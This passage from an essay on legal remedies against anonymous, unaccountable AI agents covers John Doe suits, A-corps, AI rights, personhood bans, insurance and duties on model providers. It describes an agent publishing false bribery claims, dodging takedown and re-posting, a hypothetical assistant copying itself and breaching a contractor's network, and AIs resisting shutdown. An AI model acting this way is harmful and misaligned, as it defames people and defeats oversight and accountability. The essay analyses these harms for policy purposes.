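The size of the gap therefore depends on the claim. There is hardly any gap for Alice's hotel room, because contract law will bind somebody. The gap is larger for the volunteer, who has to prove carelessness and may have to prove knowledge, and largest for crimes that require intent. Better rules on fault could narrow it, but Gervais and Nay's solution attributes conduct to "identifiable human principals", and Shambaugh never learned who operated MJ Rathbun. According to HIIG's article, he rejected the agent's code because his project, matplotlib, requires every contribution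 to have a human contact who can take responsibility for it.

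## What happens when no responsible person can be found?

Suppose the freelancer used a false name to set up Paul Harmon and has since disappeared. The agent is still running, and its blog still falsely claims that the volunteer takes bribes. That claim has cost the volunteer a $20,000 consulting job. In the United States, the freelancer was the only realistic defendant. The volunteer wants the post taken down, the agent stopped and compensation for the lost job. Existing law helps somewhat with the post but very little with the rest. Lawyers and legislators have proposed several remedies, but most of them work much better for agents whose operators register them than for one like Harmon.

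### Suing John Doe

An American can sue a defendant whose name they don't know, usually as "John Doe", and ask the court for subpoenas that make companies hand over account records. The US Constitution protects anonymous speech, so courts first check that the claim is serious. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court required the claimant to provide evidence for every part of a defamation claim that was within their control. They didn't need evidence of the poster's state of mind, since nobody can prove what an unknown person was thinking. The volunteer could probably pass this test with a sworn denial and a letter from the lost client.

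If the volunteer passes the test, the records they get may not include a name. They need separate subpoenas for GitHub, the mail provider and the hosting company, any of which may have deleted its records by the time the subpoena arrives. If the freelancer used a prepaid card and connected through Tor, the volunteer can't trace them any further.

The volunteer also has only one year to sue for defamation in California and New York. California courts let a claimant sue an unnamed "Doe" defendant before the deadline and add the name later, but many federal courts don't. Even if the volunteer identifies the defendant, that person may have no money or may live abroad, where a foreign court would have to enforce the judgment.

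GitHub can remove the post under its own rules, but an American court generally can't force it to. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a judgment against a former client over reviews on Yelp, and the trial court had ordered Yelp to delete them. California's Supreme Court threw out that order, largely because of Section 230.

English law does more for people who can't identify the author. To keep one of its main defences, a website that receives a proper complaint must pass it to the poster within 48 hours. If the poster doesn't answer within five days, or the site has no way to reach them, the site must take the post down. This procedure works when an operator has vanished and nobody replies. Harmon, however, reads its own mail, so it could reply on time, refuse to remove the post, and supply the full name and postal address that the rules require. The site could then leave the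 post up, as long as these details weren't obviously false.

None of this stops the agent, which could publish the accusation again on another site the next day.

### A company for every agent

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes that agents should act through companies to solve two problems of identity. "Thin" identity connects an agent's actions to a human being. "Thick" identity distinguishes one agent from another, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved.

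In their example of the second problem, someone asks a home assistant to fix a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent or as eighteen, and nobody can establish which of them, or which of the other models, made the decision.

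The proposed solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would record its owner and its public keys. An AI manager would hold the master signing key and could issue other agents tokens that grant narrower powers.

Suppose the freelancer had registered an A-corp under a real name and used it to run ten copies of Harmon. Copy 3 has a token for proposing code, copy 7 has one for publishing on the blog, and copy 9 has one for spending up to $20. The bribery post is signed with copy 7's token. The volunteer checks the signature against the registry and finds the A-corp, and an investigator can follow the record of tokens back to the master key. Nobody has to decide whether copies 3 and 7 are the same agent, because the law would treat anything signed with the company's credentials as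 the company's act. The company couldn't escape liability by arguing that copy 7 had exceeded its orders or by deleting it.

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to solve the thick problem without anyone having to look inside the models. If a court fines an A-corp, its AIs have less money and computing power to pursue their goals. The manager therefore has a reason to give powerful tokens only to agents that share its goals, and A-corps that choose badly will run out of money. This is plausible for an agent that runs a business. But Harmon gives its work away and runs on the freelancer's credit card, so a fine would give it little reason to behave differently.

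The signature rule also leaves a large gap. An action legally counts as an A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's certificate, so an agent could sign invoices but post insults without signing them. The bribery post would still not be attributable to anyone.

When a post does carry a signature, the A-corp would pay first. Its owners would normally risk only the money they had put into it, so an A-corp with $300 would pay the volunteer $300 of the $20,000. Courts could make the owners pay the rest if, for example, they had given the company too little money for its risks or had used it to hide a fraud. An owner who had been careless in creating the agent would also remain personally liable.

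An operator could evade the A-corp scheme by paying a stranger to be the registered owner. But operators can already hide more easily behind an ordinary company. Gervais and Nay point out that the law of several American states lets an AI run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Delaware and Wyoming don't require such a company to name its owners when it registers, whereas the A-corp scheme would at least put a name on file.

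Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration wouldn't protect strangers. A customer can insist on dealing with a registered agent, but the victim of a deepfake never chose to deal with any agent, and neither did the volunteer. They therefore want the law to eventually require A-corps for agents that take significant actions in public. They also mention a lighter version that would cover only high-risk fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure, and so would not cover Harmon's blog.

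### Suing the agent itself

Two of the same authors have proposed giving advanced AI systems legal rights of their own. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would let them make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. The purpose is to prevent a war between humans and AI. A capable AI whose goals differ from ours has reason to resist being switched off, and people who expect resistance have reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this with invented payoffs:

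| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back if the other side doesn't attack, and 1,000 or 0 if it does. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred 3,000. Enforceable contracts let them trade instead. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, each has 5,001 after 1,667 trades, which is more than either could have gained from a surprise attack.

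The result depends on how patient both sides are. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than immediate ones) and write that including it would generally just require more trades. But with their numbers, if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and attacking is again the better choice. The numbers are only illustrations, so this doesn't refute the argument, but it shows that rights would keep the peace only where trade was valuable enough.

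More important for the volunteer, an AI with property has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish an AI achieves little if it owns nothing and expects humans to switch it off anyway. An AI with a bank account could pay damages, and a court could bar it from certain kinds of business. They would attach duties to the rights, such as disclosing information to regulators and logging how it uses its computing power. They would not give it a right to copy itself or broad privacy rights.

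Harmon probably wouldn't qualify, because the proposal is meant for AIs that reason strategically and are powerful enough to threaten people. If it did, the volunteer would have to decide which AI to sue. In episode 44 of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety research, the host asked Salib whether "one AI" means a copy of the model's weights, the weights plus the surrounding software, or a single conversation. Salib agreed that this was very unclear. The A-corp is partly an answer to that question.

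An agent could also avoid paying by holding little money. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins who don't mind which of them a court punishes, as long as the other stays free. One twin could confess to everything while the other kept the money, and two copies of an agent might do the same.

Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, objects to personhood for a different reason. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, Schiavi uses the attack on Scott Shambaugh to argue that personhood would permit "responsibility laundering", in which people disown their agents by blaming them. Schiavi would instead require every agent to have a publicly named "human-of-record", who would set the limits of what the agent may do, could always switch it off, and would remain answerable even if it exceeded those limits.

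*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) partly answers this by suggesting that the law could keep duties on an AI's makers and users even if it recognised the AI as a person. That seems right, since employers have to pay for harm their employees cause at work, even though employees are persons. But legislators would have to write this into the law. Otherwise, the freelancer could give Harmon $50 and leave it as the only one the volunteer could sue. Schiavi's scheme has a different problem, because somebody has to name the human-of-record, and MJ Rathbun's operator would not have done so.

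Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reject the fear among some opponents of AI rights that rights would make a dangerous system harder to shut down. They argue that a government can dissolve a company it has created, so it could also shut down an AI that had only a company's rights. Even if a future AI had the fundamental rights of a human being, they argue, American law would allow officials to suspend it as long as they saved its weights and current state. Alexander and Simon compare this to quarantine or detention before trial. They don't think today's language models qualify for such rights. Harmon, which has no rights, keeps running because the volunteer can't find the server.

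### The states that have said no

Several American states have ruled out AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and a bill that Oklahoma's House passed by 94 votes to 2 in March. Tennessee enacted a similar law in April, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. The law excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state's statutes.

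One of the legislators' worries was that companies would use AI to avoid responsibility. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop them from shifting blame for accidents "onto the AI". *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) describes Ohio's bill as an attempt to outlaw the defence that the AI did it. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* makes the owner or user responsible for any harm an AI system causes and voids any attempt to hold the system itself liable. The Regulatory Review accepts the worry about companies but objects that these laws have no expiry date or means of reconsidering them as the science changes.

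Ohio's approach has a more basic problem for the volunteer. It establishes that the freelancer is responsible, which was never really in doubt, but doesn't help the volunteer find the freelancer.

These laws could also obstruct A-corps. Utah's statute (Utah Legislature, 2024) forbids government bodies to recognise legal personhood in AI, including the kind that companies have. An A-corp might still be allowed, because the legal person would be a company with human owners. Ohio's bill would be a greater obstacle, since it would bar AI systems from serving as a company's officers, directors or managers. However, the bill is largely consistent with the A-corp proposal on undercapitalised companies, as it would let courts pursue the people behind an AI company if they had deliberately left it short of money.

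### Registration, insurance and bonds

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating robots somewhat like cars, with registration numbers, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The resolution also suggested making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", which got most of the attention. Compulsory insurance was arguably more useful, because an insurer can pay when the person responsible can't.

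If the law had required the freelancer to insure Harmon and let victims claim directly from the insurer, as victims of car accidents can in the European Union, the freelancer's disappearance would matter much less. The law could instead require a bond, where the freelancer pays a company to guarantee, say, $25,000. The company pays valid claims and then tries to recover the money from the freelancer. Either arrangement could cover the volunteer's $20,000, provided that it covered defamation. Because insurers and bond companies stand to lose money, they also have a good reason to check whom they are backing, and would probably do so more carefully than GitHub checks new users.

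Operators would pay for this through premiums and fees. Nobody has much data on how often unattended agents defame people, so insurers might charge a lot or refuse to cover them. A large company could afford that, but a student with a home-made agent might give up the project or not register it.

An agent's insurance can also lapse while the agent keeps running. CTAS (2026), which advises Tennessee's county governments, describes a new state law that generally requires applicants to show proof of insurance, valid for at least 30 days, before a clerk will process a vehicle's first registration. A similar rule for agents would do little about an agent whose operator forgot about it after six months. The insurer would have to report the lapsed policy to someone who could switch the agent off.

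The comparison with cars is weakest on evasion, because a police officer can see that a car has no number plate, whereas an unregistered agent on GitHub looks like a person. Even a number plate doesn't always identify the driver. In 2013 a hit-and-run driver injured Bianca Cameron in England. She had the car's number, but its registered keeper refused to identify the driver, and the insurer believed that the person named on the policy did not exist. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that she could not sue the unnamed driver, because there was no way to notify them of the claim.

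Cameron could still apply to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates the victims of untraced drivers. British motor insurers fund the bureau, so in effect honest drivers pay for the ones who get away. A similar fund for agents, perhaps financed by a small charge on every purchase of model access, could compensate victims even if the agent was never registered.

Defamation would be hard for such a fund to cover. A doctor can examine a broken leg, but the fund would have to decide whether the volunteer had taken bribes, with nobody to argue the other side. People could also have an agent defame them so that they could claim compensation. A cautious legislature would probably start by covering only injuries and property damage, which would leave the volunteer without compensation.

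### Cutting off agents that nobody answers for

The remaining option is to put duties on the companies that agents depend on. Banks already have to verify who their customers are. In the European Union, online marketplaces must collect traders' names, addresses and proof of identity before letting them sell to consumers. Harmon sells nothing, so neither rule would have applied to it.

Arbel and colleagues want a similar duty for agents. Businesses and platforms would have to check an agent's A-corp credentials before dealing with it, and those that didn't could share liability for harm the agent caused. Unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system. As with a card payment, the issuer could keep the owner's name from the platform and disclose it only when a court or investigator required it.

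This would give the volunteer a defendant with money. If GitHub had let an unregistered agent publish the bribery post, GitHub might owe the $20,000. But Congress would first have to change Section 230, and GitHub would have to recognise which of its users were agents. It can see only an account called Paul Harmon with a photograph of a man in his thirties. If the penalty for missing an agent were high, GitHub's safest response would be to demand identification from everyone, and much of the harm would fall on people with good reasons to write under a pseudonym.

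The developer whose model Harmon runs on has an easier task. Requests from an agent normally include a list of the tools it can use, so the developer can often tell that it is serving an agent without examining GitHub users. It also bills a customer every month. A law could require it to verify that customer's identity, pass on complaints, and suspend the account if nobody replied within, say, five days. This borrows from the English rule for websites, except that the reply would have to come from the verified person, so an answer from a mailbox that Harmon reads wouldn't count.

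Such a rule might well have worked on MJ Rathbun, whose operator took six days to come forward. But it would have to cover every company whose models the agent used, or the operator could switch to another. The volunteer also doesn't know which model Harmon runs on, so complaints would need a shared channel, or an agent ID that identified the right company. Developers would have to pay for the identity checks and the staff, and would pass the cost on to their customers. Some customers would also lose a working agent for a few days because a rival had filed a false complaint.

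If Harmon ran on an openly downloadable model, the duty would have to fall on the hosting company and the payment firm that handles the hosting rent. An operator could avoid both companies by running the agent at home or on a hacked computer.

Arbel and colleagues think unregistered agents would have trouble operating anyway. They compare a stolen copy of a model's weights to DNA in a test tube, harmless until somebody pays for the computing power to run it. This argument is reasonable for an agent running a company or a large research project, but much less convincing for Harmon, because a small model on the freelancer's own computer could write the bribery post in under a minute and publish it on a free blog. The volunteer would then have to start again with the blog's host.
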